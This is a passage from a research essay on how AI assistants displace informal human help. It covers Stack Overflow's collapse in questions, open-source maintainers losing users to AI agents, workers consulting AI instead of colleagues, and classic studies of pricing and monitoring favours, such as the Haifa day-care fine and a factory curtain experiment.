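As in the Boston model of Airbnb and crime, αₚ and λₜ remove lasting differences between the sites and changes common to all of them. *Treated* is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much further posting fell on Stack Overflow than on the other sites. The estimate was −0.163, or 15% fewer posts on average over the six months. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

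Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider the 25% a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites also used ChatGPT. But the figure combines questions and answers. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison year was also turbulent, and the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine is visible in the data.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) reached a similar result with a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*. They predicted Stack Overflow's traffic from a weighted mix of other popular websites that had tracked it closely before ChatGPT's release. By March 2023, the site had about a million fewer visits a day than predicted, a 12% shortfall. They also found that users asked markedly fewer questions than in the same months a year earlier.

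### Fewer than 1,000 questions a month

Those early estimates now look small. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the number of new questions from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

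Figures for individual recent months are rough. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports 1,076 questions for June 2026, while KIberblick's later count is 1,705. For July, KIberblick's count is the lower of the two. The database excludes deleted questions, which could explain why a later count is lower but not why it is higher. Both sources show a fall of more than 99% since 2014.

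Over the same period, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 in Stack Overflow's annual survey, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

AI cannot have caused the whole decline, since questions fell by almost half before ChatGPT existed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* attributes much of this to moderation. Moderators closed duplicate and off-topic questions to keep the site tidy, and by 2018 users were complaining that newcomers struggled to post anything that stayed open. The site had intentionally made asking questions hard work to protect the quality of its answers, and some people who might have contributed more answers gave up.

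Still, moderation had been strict for years, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden drop that began in the weeks after the release. If questions had kept falling by the same number each month as they did between March 2014 and November 2022, the site would have received about 66,000 in September 2026. Strict moderation probably made people want to leave, and they could do so more easily once AI offered an alternative. The decline may then have reinforced itself, because people who get less help and company from a site have less reason to keep contributing.

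### Were the missing questions only repeats?

If AI mainly replaced questions that Stack Overflow had already answered, the public stock of answers would lose little. Early evidence partly supports this. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, in which posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, or 10,669 a month. Questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. That increase didn't last, because the site's total number of questions in September 2026 was smaller than the increase alone.

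Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the share of badly rated questions on the site stayed flat. It should have dropped if people had taken only their worst questions to ChatGPT, so the votes give less support to that idea.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions posted between 2020 and 2025. The share graded basic fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share graded advanced rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in subjects with plenty of older posts for AI systems to learn from.

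These are shares of a shrinking total, however. AI replaced easy questions first, but most of the hard ones have gone as well. Han and colleagues drew their main results from questions about the programming language Python, though they found similar shifts across 30 languages. If the same shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, even though their share more than tripled.

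### Newcomers who do not come back

Researchers disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts posting questions rose after the release, so newer users seemed to be dropping out. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by people who had never posted before fell by only 8% relative to the comparison sites. Posts fell by about 22% among people with one to ten earlier posts and among those with 11 to 100, and by 15% among those with more than 100.

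The two findings are consistent if people still arrived with a first question but returned less often with a second. A study by Junlei Du and colleagues also suggests this pattern. According to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), the study examined seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, and found that the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half where AI answers best, with little change among committed regulars. Many experts on these sites began by asking basic questions, so a community could stay busy for a while with its existing members and then run short of people to replace them.

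Regular contributors seem to be leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study in which Kenny Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found high-reputation users withdrawing at an accelerating rate. TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* explains that experts feel unrewarded when AI offers the same solutions faster. They may also have withdrawn simply because they had fewer questions to answer and a smaller audience to impress.

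AI also led some people to answer more questions. Kim and colleagues found that users who had mainly asked questions posted fewer of them in the year after ChatGPT's release but wrote more answers. These answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Stack Overflow had banned AI-generated posts, and askers who wanted ChatGPT's opinion could get it directly. Users who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. A count of the people who answered would not have shown this difference.

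### Did social ties protect Reddit?

Burtch and colleagues studied Reddit forums covering Stack Overflow's most popular topics and found no detectable fall in posting after ChatGPT's release. They attribute this to Reddit's "social fabric". Stack Overflow exists to exchange information, whereas developers also go to Reddit for each other's company, which ChatGPT was less able to replace.

This is an inference, since they did not measure ties between users but relied on earlier research describing Reddit's developer communities as more sociable. Reddit users also post news, jokes, opinions and career worries. Suppose a subreddit gets 100 posts a day, of which 30 are technical questions. If a quarter of those questions go to ChatGPT instead, total posts fall by only 7.5%, which could easily be lost in ordinary variation. Some people may also have moved from Stack Overflow to Reddit, hiding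 a decline in Reddit's activity. The data end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

Burtch and colleagues also read the departure of newer Stack Overflow users as a sign that people with weaker attachments leave first. But newcomers tend to ask simpler questions, and those were the ones ChatGPT could answer.

Kim and colleagues cite later research on Reddit, which found that expert users cut their activity in certain subreddits with a high proportion of loyal users. This further complicates the explanation, because social ties should have protected those subreddits best. Newcomers posted more in subreddits about factual topics, perhaps because AI helped them write. Social ties probably keep people in a forum they visit for company, but those people may still stop answering technical questions there. To find out, researchers would need to count only the technical questions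 and compare subreddits where the same people often talk to each other with those where they rarely do.

### Free software without visitors

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change, usually for free. Its maintainers fix faults, write documentation and review other people's changes. Many maintainers depend on users noticing them. A programmer who reads the documentation may report a bug, hire the maintainer as a consultant or buy a paid extra. AI agents can now choose and combine open-source packages for a user who never learns their names. In what programmers call "vibe coding", they describe what they want and leave the code to an AI system.

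Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of what happens next:

1. Developers pay to write a package before they know how good it will be.
2. They share it only if the expected reward covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it.
3. Users choose a package and use it either directly or through an AI agent. Agents handle a share *v* of all use.
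4. Only direct users reward the developer, so the average reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of its old level.
5. Agents make packages easier to use, and this also makes new software cheaper to write, because developers build on existing packages.
6. Developers keep entering until the expected reward no longer exceeds the cost.

If only developers use agents and everyone else still visits the projects, the model predicts more development and better packages. Once ordinary users switch too, the loss of reward outweighs the saving in cost. The benefit to users is

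*U* = *q* × *u* × *n*^(1/σ)

where *q* is average quality, *u* is ease of use and *n* is the number of shared packages. The parameter σ describes how readily one package can stand in for another, and Koren and colleagues set it at about 1.5. With their other preferred values, the long-run changes when agents handle 70% of use are:

| | Long-run change |
|---|---|
| Ease of use | +49% |
| Average quality | −5% |
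| Number of shared packages | −70% |
| Benefit to users | −36% |

In this example, agents cut the cost of development by about 12%. The reward per user could then fall by 11% without driving developers away, but it falls by 70%. Keeping as many developers as before would require users who work through agents to bring in 84% as much as direct users. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, much as Spotify pays musicians.

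The fourth step matters most to the argument. It treats every reward as dependent on direct contact, but firms also pay employees to maintain software they rely on. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. They calculate that 84% of rewards would have to be independent of how people use the software if agents' users contributed nothing, and they think the actual share is well below that in many projects. Another assumption in the model is that people remain essential to writing software. If agents can do much of the maintenance, packages might survive with fewer people maintaining them.

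Their most direct evidence comes from Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, while public questions about it have declined. Its creator reports that visits to the documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. This is what the model predicts, but Tailwind is only one business, and AI may also have reduced demand for its products by generating similar ones. The case does show why downloads are no longer a good guide to a project's health. They used to suggest that people knew about a project, but now an AI agent may download it for a user who has never heard of it.

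### The few people who connect projects

Contact with users can bring a project new members as well as money. Corremonte (2026), in *AI is Accelerating our Social Debt*, describes how newcomers used to join open-source projects. They got stuck and asked for help in public, and someone in the project noticed them and invited them in. If they ask a chatbot instead, nobody in the community notices them, and they may never find out that there is a community to join. A chatbot can also feel safer to people who suspect they are not welcome. Meanwhile, maintainers have to read a growing number of AI-generated contributions. Corremonte has no figures for lost newcomers, and she stresses that burnout and exclusion in these communities predate AI by decades.

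Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems*, measured how much such relationships can matter in 464 open-source cybersecurity projects with 11,372 contributors. They grouped them into communities that mostly worked together, and found that 36 people produced half of the accepted contributions that crossed between communities.

Projects were considerably less likely to accept contributions from outside their community, and took longer to process them. But when contributors had permission to change the receiving project's code, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 times as high and the wait was 66% shorter. Having worked with many other communities made no difference. Gomez Tejeiro and colleagues compared the same people across projects, so general programming skill alone does not explain the advantage. Skill with that particular project might partly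 explain it, since projects give this permission to people who have done good work there.

They suggest that people also build trust through slow, contested reviews, and that this trust makes later reviews quick. An AI tool that removed the delay might also remove some of the trust. Most activity takes place within communities, so the overall figures would hardly change if those 36 people stopped. The data end in May 2022, before AI assistants were in common use, so they provide a baseline for measuring AI's effect but no evidence of the effect itself.

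### Whether AI systems will miss the questions

Stack Overflow rejects the idea that its knowledge is disappearing. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that people now reach its answers through AI systems trained on them. It also says that 64% of respondents to its latest survey visit less often for simple questions, while developers report asking more advanced questions and visiting to check what an AI system told them. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses, but people who have abandoned the site are probably less likely to fill it in. The company is right that its old answers are still there, but its reply does not explain where new ones will come from when the site gets about 30 questions a day.

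Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that AI systems will suffer too, because AI-written text is a poor substitute for human writing in training new models. They compare it to photocopying a photocopy. So far, though, models have become better at programming. Koren and colleagues report that the best model in 2024 resolved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in software projects, and that a later model from the same family resolved 74.2% by early 2026. By then, people had almost stopped posting public questions. Models can also learn from code, documentation and running programs to see whether they work, so the shortage of new forum posts has not stopped them from improving.

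A shortage of public questions could still matter for new tools with little documentation, where only people who have run into a fault know about it. SWE-bench is not designed to test this. Researchers could compare how well AI systems handle software released since 2023 with how well they handle older software of similar size and popularity. If the gap is small once the systems can read the documentation, the missing questions do little harm to people who use AI.

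Even then, less of the knowledge would be public. When a user tells a chatbot that its suggestion failed and then finds what works, the company that runs the chatbot may learn from the exchange, but a rival company or a beginner using a search engine cannot. According to KIberblick, five people on a team may now ask their own assistants the same question and get five slightly different answers, none with a date and comments to show whether it still applies.

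The loss is therefore partly informational, though AI makes up for much of that, at least for people with access to a good system. The social loss is harder to estimate. Many beginners on Stack Overflow had their questions closed and were treated harshly, and they may be glad to avoid both. But some of them would have stayed, answered other people's questions and become known for it. Stack Overflow has launched a trial service where AI agents share and verify solutions with one another. If it works, it could rebuild some of the public stock of answers, but newcomers would not get to know other people through it.

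## Asking an AI system instead of a colleague or classmate

Most questions colleagues ask each other never reach a public site like Stack Overflow. A new programmer might ask the person at the next desk why a test keeps failing and get an answer within two minutes. AI systems can now answer many of these questions at least as well, without interrupting anyone. Conversations between colleagues like this leave no record, so researchers have to study them through surveys, interviews and short experiments.

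### What else a quick question does

A newcomer who only wants to fix a test might ask the person at the next desk and learn that this colleague wrote the payment system. The newcomer now knows whom to ask about payments, and the colleague knows what the newcomer is working on. The newcomer also owes a small favour, which makes it easier for the colleague to ask for one later. Both have had some practice explaining a problem to each other.

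An AI system can give the same answer without any of these by-products. Suppose asking a colleague takes five minutes of each person's time, while an AI system answers in one minute. Using the AI system saves nine minutes. But if one in 20 questions to a colleague later saves three hours, because somebody knows whom to ring when the payment system fails, the by-products also save nine minutes per question on average. In a workplace where such emergencies are rarer, asking the AI system would be the better use of time.

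The first few questions to a colleague probably reveal more about what that colleague knows than the fiftieth. A team could therefore lose little by taking most of its questions to AI, but lose a great deal by taking the rest there too. For the same reason, the ten-hour worker's last two hours of helping were the most valuable.

Ed Anderson, a professor at the University of Texas who models how teams learn, describes two ways AI could erode a team's knowledge of who knows what. With AI's help, people may specialise so quickly that they stop understanding one another's work. AI may also take over tasks through which the team used to build shared knowledge. His models show how this could happen, but not how often it does.

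People can also lose practice in dealing with each other. Fortune uses the term "social offloading" for habits such as asking AI how to answer a stressful email from a manager. The reply may well be better, but the employee learns less about handling the manager.

It is harder to show that informal contact makes teams perform better. Smashing Magazine's *The "Bug-Free" Workforce* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a figure of 35% more successful outcomes for teams with the most informal interaction. But people may also chat more when their work is going well.

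### A survey of more than a thousand desk workers

In October 2026, Kate Niederhoffer and four co-authors published *Team Dynamics Weaken When Employees Turn to AI Instead of Colleagues* in Harvard Business Review. They surveyed more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries, as the blogger Werdmuller (2026) reports in *AI can weaken relationships between people*. Workers who used AI more heavily in place of teammates reported lower trust and weaker coordination within their teams.

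Werdmuller puts the drop in both at 20% or more, and writes as though asking AI caused it. He does not give the scale for either measure. If workers rated their trust on a five-point scale, for instance, a 20% difference could mean 4 versus 3.2.

Such a link could also run the other way, because people who don't trust their colleagues have a good reason to ask an AI system instead. Remote work or a bad manager could lower trust and also make colleagues harder to reach. People who are unhappy at work may also answer every question about the team negatively.

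*AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social* (2026) describes an earlier BetterUp finding that workers who asked AI for feedback they used to get from mentors and managers tended to report less team coordination and more burnout. BetterUp, where Niederhoffer is chief scientist, sells workplace coaching, so it benefits if firms worry about how their staff get on. The article also reports that Cisco, a technology company with no stake in coaching, found in January 2026 that its most active AI users trusted their teams less than its intermittent users did. Cisco's finding makes it less likely that BetterUp's commercial interest produced the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the AI use or the distrust came first.

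Niederhoffer and her co-authors also note that people consistently underestimate how much they will enjoy a conversation. If so, someone who avoids a colleague to save trouble may be making a mistake even by their own standards. An employee who asks AI might lose out regardless of what anyone else does, unlike the tenants with the laundry app, who each gained by using it and lost only because the others used it too.

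### An automated partner in a video game

Experiments can avoid the problem of cause and effect by deciding at random who works with AI. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) did this in *Super Mario Meets AI*, using a Nintendo game in which players have one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, describes the procedure:

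1. Each person played four rounds alone, which gave the researchers a measure of skill.
2. The researchers formed 110 teams of two. Two teams shared a screen and made up a "firm", so players had to work with their partner and avoid bumping into the other team.
3. All the teams played six rounds.
4. In some teams, the game's built-in AI player then replaced one person for another six rounds.

Playing alone, the AI player collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of the people beat it. But in the first round after the change, teams with an AI player collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the last round.

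Even then, the teams may not have been getting the full benefit of the AI player. If solo scores added up, two average people would collect 12.8 ingredients and a person with the AI player would collect 13.9, or about 9% more. Instead, teams with the AI player ended up level with the others. Some of the coordination problem may therefore have remained, although solo scores may be a poor guide to teamwork on a crowded screen.

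People with an AI partner were worse at anticipating each other's movements and collided more, according to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*. In surveys, 84% preferred their human teammates, although a better score earned the whole team a bigger bonus. Players distrusted the AI, and more so after playing with it. Highly skilled teams did no worse with the AI and collected slightly more ingredients.

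Some of the drop might have come from losing a familiar partner, because a new human player would also have needed time to fit in. Asked about this, Kogut pointed out that all-human teams also did worse when the other team in their firm received an AI player, and that these teams accounted for half of the firms' lost output. The disruption therefore spread, but an unfamiliar person moving unpredictably might also have got in the other team's way. Replacing some players with human strangers would better test how much of the drop came from losing a familiar partner.

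### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, which Dell'Acqua also co-wrote, is much more favourable to AI. It reports an experiment run between May and July 2024 with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. The 2025 working paper gives 776, leaving out 15 people with incomplete surveys. Each person spent a day working on a real problem from their own business unit, such as a new product or package.

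The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI system based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who worked together by video call. Experts then scored the solutions without knowing who had produced them or how. The table shows how many standard deviations each group scored above people who worked alone without AI.

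| | Solutions | Quality | Rise in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed. Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

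Among people who had AI, adding a partner raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. A company that judged the work by average quality could therefore stop pairing people and get nearly twice as many solutions from the same staff. The two departments would then have one less occasion to meet.

If the company cared most about outstanding ideas, it would have a reason to keep the pairs. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a solution in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pairs without AI were also the best at judging their own work. They picked the best of their five initial ideas about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time.

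Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant for the company. The participants had signed up for a programme to learn about AI, so they may have been keener on it than their colleagues. Neither point explains why experts gave higher scores to solutions made with AI without knowing which ones had involved it, but the second could explain some of the enthusiasm.

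### Why the two experiments disagree

The AI player in the video game replaced a partner, whereas the AI at Procter & Gamble was added without replacing anyone in a pair. The game also required split-second coordination with a machine that couldn't explain its next move, while the Procter & Gamble staff could question their AI system, ignore it or rewrite its output.

The two experiments also differed in how long participants had worked together. The players had six rounds to develop a routine before the change, while most of the Procter & Gamble pairs were strangers who worked together for one day. An experiment on strangers can show that AI replaces some of the benefits of a partner, but not what happens to colleagues who have helped each other for years.

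Neither experiment measured whether people would ask each other for help again. *The Cybernetic Teammate* measures social engagement by changes in feelings during the task, such as excitement, energy and frustration. A person can feel excited after a day of working with an AI system and still not know anyone in the other department. The video game study measured trust, but its players had no expertise to ask one another about.

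Another experiment, described by United Nations University, comes closer to measuring social contact. People who made advertisements with an AI partner sent 23% fewer social messages than people with a human partner. The university calls this a saving in "social coordination costs". It saved effort in making the advertisements, but colleagues also get to know each other through such messages.

### Students who are told to ask ChatGPT

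Students provide some of the most detailed accounts of people asking each other for help less often. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen described AI coming between the person asking for help and the person giving it.

One student had never used generative AI, but when she asked friends for a hint, they gave her code that ChatGPT had written. Another sometimes asked ChatGPT a classmate's question, passed on the answer and was warmly thanked, though she felt she had done nothing. A third noticed that anyone who admitted to struggling was now likely to hear "just ChatGPT that instead".

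A refusal of this kind may do more damage than a question nobody asks, because someone whose friend has sent them away may hesitate to ask again, while someone who quietly uses ChatGPT can still go to a friend next time. In the van-rental experiment, workers gave less advice when an algorithm evaluated them. These friends differ from those workers because they may sincerely believe they are recommending a better source.

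Students also described losing contact with people they didn't know well. Classes still had their own groups on Discord, a chat service, but hardly anyone posted there. A fourth-year student on the board of an honour society saw less contact between beginners and experienced students. Another student valued talking to people because they told him things he hadn't thought to ask about, which is difficult to get from an AI system that only responds to questions.

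Hou and colleagues describe these accounts as anecdotal and call for studies to confirm them. They also write that students unanimously perceived a reduction in peer interactions, but by their own count 11 out of 17 had noticed effects on their community. The interviewers asked directly whether AI had affected social life, which may have prompted students to blame AI for changes with other causes. One student thought his classmates had become less social but said he still asked his friends how they had solved a problem. If many people notice a decline in others but not in themselves, the decline may be smaller than these accounts suggest.

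### Engineers who ask Claude first

In August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Claude had become the first place staff took questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee reported asking far more questions than before and taking 80–90% of them to Claude.

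How much less the employee asked colleagues depends on their total number of questions as well as that percentage. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks Claude 85% of their questions. If they now ask 30 questions a week in total, four or five still go to colleagues. If they ask 60, nine do, almost as many as before. About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams collaborated.

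Some people missed being needed. A senior engineer found it sad that junior colleagues brought fewer questions, but added that they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". If this is right, the newcomers benefited and the loss fell mainly on the mentor, at least at first. The newcomers may lose out later if they need a recommendation or advice that depends on knowing the company.

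Tim Mackinnon, the programmer who scored zero, spent his days answering this kind of question. His bank's metric didn't count that help, and Anthropic's output figures wouldn't either. When Anthropic's engineering department adopted the company's AI coding tool, the number of code changes each engineer completed per day rose by 67%, but that figure doesn't measure whether a junior engineer now knows fewer people.

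Anthropic's staff are unusual, and those with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also knew their answers were not anonymous, which probably encouraged praise for the company's product and makes their complaints about lost contact somewhat more believable. The study is more than a year old, and AI systems have since become much more capable, so fewer questions are likely to need a colleague now.

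### When asking a person is costly or humiliating

Some people are relieved not to have to ask another person. One Anthropic employee no longer felt bad about taking up a colleague's time. A student in the interviews said that asking a person meant judging their tone and whether they were in a hurry, while with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite". Hou and colleagues cite earlier research in which students preferred AI partly because they feared being a burden or looking foolish.

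A question to an AI system doesn't replace a conversation if the person would otherwise have asked no one. A student who used to spend whole evenings stuck on one problem now gets past such problems with an AI system's help and enjoys programming more. Counting every question to AI as a lost exchange between people would treat this student's progress as harm.

But some students still felt embarrassed when they used AI. Seven of the 17 brought up shame or stigma about using it, unprompted. In one seminar that allowed AI, some students avoided it because they didn't want to look as though they were cheating. One student felt comfortable using it in front of friends, who would understand, but not in front of strangers.

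People who find asking hardest may have the most to gain from knowing their classmates. One student who uses AI every day said he doesn't go out of his way to socialise, and that relying on AI could leave him more isolated in his room. He also recognised that someone on their own might never hear about jobs or how to improve a CV. Hou and colleagues expect this to matter most for students whose parents did not go to university, because they can't get the same advice at home. AI could tell these students a good deal about how universities work, but it couldn't introduce them to an older student who has heard of an internship.

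### Whether teams suffer later

The accounts from students and engineers make it fairly clear that people in some settings ask each other fewer questions. A post by teaiops, *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less*, cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which half of employees reported using AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. Employees who had done this only once could have said yes, so the survey shows how widespread the practice is but not how often each person does it. There is much less evidence that teams work worse as a result, and almost none that covers more than a few weeks.

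A longer experiment shows why results from a single day can mislead. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 17 student teams an AI teammate for weekly sessions of about ten minutes over five weeks. In nine teams the AI challenged quick agreement, and in the other eight it invited quieter members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions. Students rated the second version less helpful throughout. Teams with that version also began with lower ratings of how well they worked together, but had overtaken the other teams by the end.

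All 17 teams had an AI teammate, so the experiment can't show whether they would have worked better without one. The teamwork rating also combined only three survey questions, whose answers agreed only loosely. The results are still a warning against choosing an AI system by how helpful people find it, since that would have favoured the version whose teams were less satisfied with their teamwork. They also suggest that designers could build AI systems that bring colleagues into a conversation. For example, a workplace assistant could answer a question about payments and then name the person who wrote the payment system.

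An employer could test whether asking AI instead of colleagues harms teams by giving an AI system to randomly chosen teams several months before the rest. Researchers would count how often people consulted each other and ask them who knew what. They could then switch the AI off and give every team an unfamiliar problem that required several people's knowledge. If the early users had become worse at finding the right colleague, they should take longer to solve it. The researchers should also repeat the test with AI available, because a team that struggles only during an outage has a much smaller problem.

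## What happens when informal help is itself priced, watched or scored

People may behave differently once an organisation prices, watches or scores what they used to do informally. Doing so is an obvious way to fix a target that does damage by leaving something out. For example, a day-care centre can charge parents who take advantage of its teachers' patience, a factory can watch its workers more closely, and a firm can count how often colleagues help one another.

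### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. If a parent was late, a teacher waited with the child, and the contract mentioned no consequence. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The centres withdrew the fine at the start of week 17 without explanation.

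The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week.

| Weeks | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, with the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, with the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness at least roughly doubled at every centre with the fine and hardly changed at the others. If the fine had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 210 chance that the six centres randomly picked for it were the six where lateness rose most. But each centre had about 34 children, so even at the higher level of lateness, roughly nine pick-ups in ten were on time.

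The better-known explanation is crowding out. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. Afterwards they were buying a service at a reasonable price. A babysitter in Israel charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent half an hour late paid about the market rate. Gneezy and Rustichini add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

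Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation is that the fine changed what parents knew about the penalty for lateness, not their sense of obligation. Parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they faced. They gradually tested this over several weeks, and still knew it after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot rule out either explanation. A centre could help to separate them by introducing a fine while warning that it might still exclude children whose parents were often late. If parents had been punctual only because they feared something worse than a fine, lateness should not rise.

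A second experiment by the same researchers gives some support to crowding out. They paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 IQ test questions. Those offered another tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. The tiny payment seems to have changed how people saw the task, although answering test questions is not much like doing a favour.

The day-care study also measured how much parents limited their use of the teachers' help, rather than how willing the teachers were to give it. Waiting with children was part of the teachers' job, and the owner kept the fines. The study is therefore weak evidence that paid visits would make French postal workers less willing to call on people for free.

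*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019) did not reproduce the result when it used short written scenarios with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants expected less lateness when there was a fine, and their moral judgements of lateness did not show the predicted change. But people imagining a day-care centre may not know how they would behave after three weeks of paying a small fine. Many American centres also charge for lateness from the start of the year, so a fine may convey less information there. The Haifa result is good evidence about the ten centres studied, but too narrow a basis for a general rule that prices destroy goodwill. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

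### A curtain around the production line

Watching people can suppress help without making them less willing to give it. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile-phone factory in southern China with 14,000 employees. Managers could see across the whole floor, and coloured hats showed everyone's role. Three Chinese-born students worked on the production lines for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

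The students quickly learned two ways of doing each job. Operators taught them faster methods, then told them to switch to the official ones whenever a manager or customer came near. One hidden method was to put bar-code stickers on a batch of covers before attaching the covers to circuit boards. A student thought this made the stickers at least four times faster to apply.

The operators hid some of the help they gave each other. The rules allowed one person per station, so people with time to spare helped a neighbour only when nobody from management was looking. "What's wrong with people helping each other when they have extra time?" one operator asked. Colleagues kept watch, and extra helpers left the line before important visitors arrived. A whiteboard showed exactly the target output every hour, regardless of what the line had made.

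The operators earned a flat rate per shift, so nobody lost pay by helping a neighbour, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages. They hid their improvements and left the suggestion boxes empty because explaining the improvements was hard work. Managers wanted data that operators did not have, and people who departed from the posted instructions risked being told off.

Bernstein had planned an experiment with more transparency. When engineers hung a curtain between two lines to separate the experimental and comparison groups, an operator remarked that everyone could be far more productive with curtains all the way round. He tested her idea instead. For five months, two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night crew, worked behind curtains while 28 other crews carried on as before.

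The curtained crews went from an average of 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, a rise of 11%, while the crews without curtains went from 219 to 218. Operators credited the gain about equally to fixing temporary problems, trying out new ideas and having fewer interruptions. They moved to whichever station had fallen behind, and learned their neighbours' jobs in quiet periods. They copied down computer error messages in English, which they could not read, and a line supporter got an engineering manager to translate them. Only part of the gain came from workers helping one another, since fewer interruptions would also have helped people who worked alone.

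The curtain hid how people worked, but the factory's computers still counted every unit. The crews moved the whiteboard outside the curtain and kept smoothing its figures for visitors. They asked for a large monitor inside the curtain to show their real output. They did not object to an accurate number that helped them run the line.

Because the experiment had only two curtained lines, a peculiarity of one line could have affected the result. Bernstein argues that workers did not speed up merely because they felt special, since the night shift believed the curtain was there for the day shift. Crews swapped between days and nights roughly every month, though, so each crew soon worked the day shift behind it too. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output and many people came inside the curtain to look. But the improvement began before that and lasted for the rest of the experiment.

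Privacy has risks that these output figures do not measure. Some operators cut the fingertips off their protective gloves when nobody was watching, because bare fingers were quicker. They considered this harmless for many tasks, but the experiment counted only defects and did not track injuries. A curtain could also hide bullying. The case for a curtain is strongest when managers can still check results and workers can get outside help if something goes wrong.

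### Counting help in performance reviews

Some firms include helping in job descriptions and consider it in reviews that affect pay or promotion. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Does formalising help at work lower its quality?* (2024) describes Yingyue Luan and Yeun Joon Kim's research on such policies. In an online study, 133 people imagined working in the human-resources team of a steel company where colleagues needed help. A one-year field experiment covered 667 employees in 149 research and development teams at a chemical company in East Asia.

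The policies made help more frequent but lowered its quality, which the researchers judged by, for example, whether a colleague's solutions were useful and reduced the recipient's workload. Employees had more reason to help for their image and less desire to help for its own sake. Luan and Kim say this desire fell partly because employees no longer felt that helping was their own choice.

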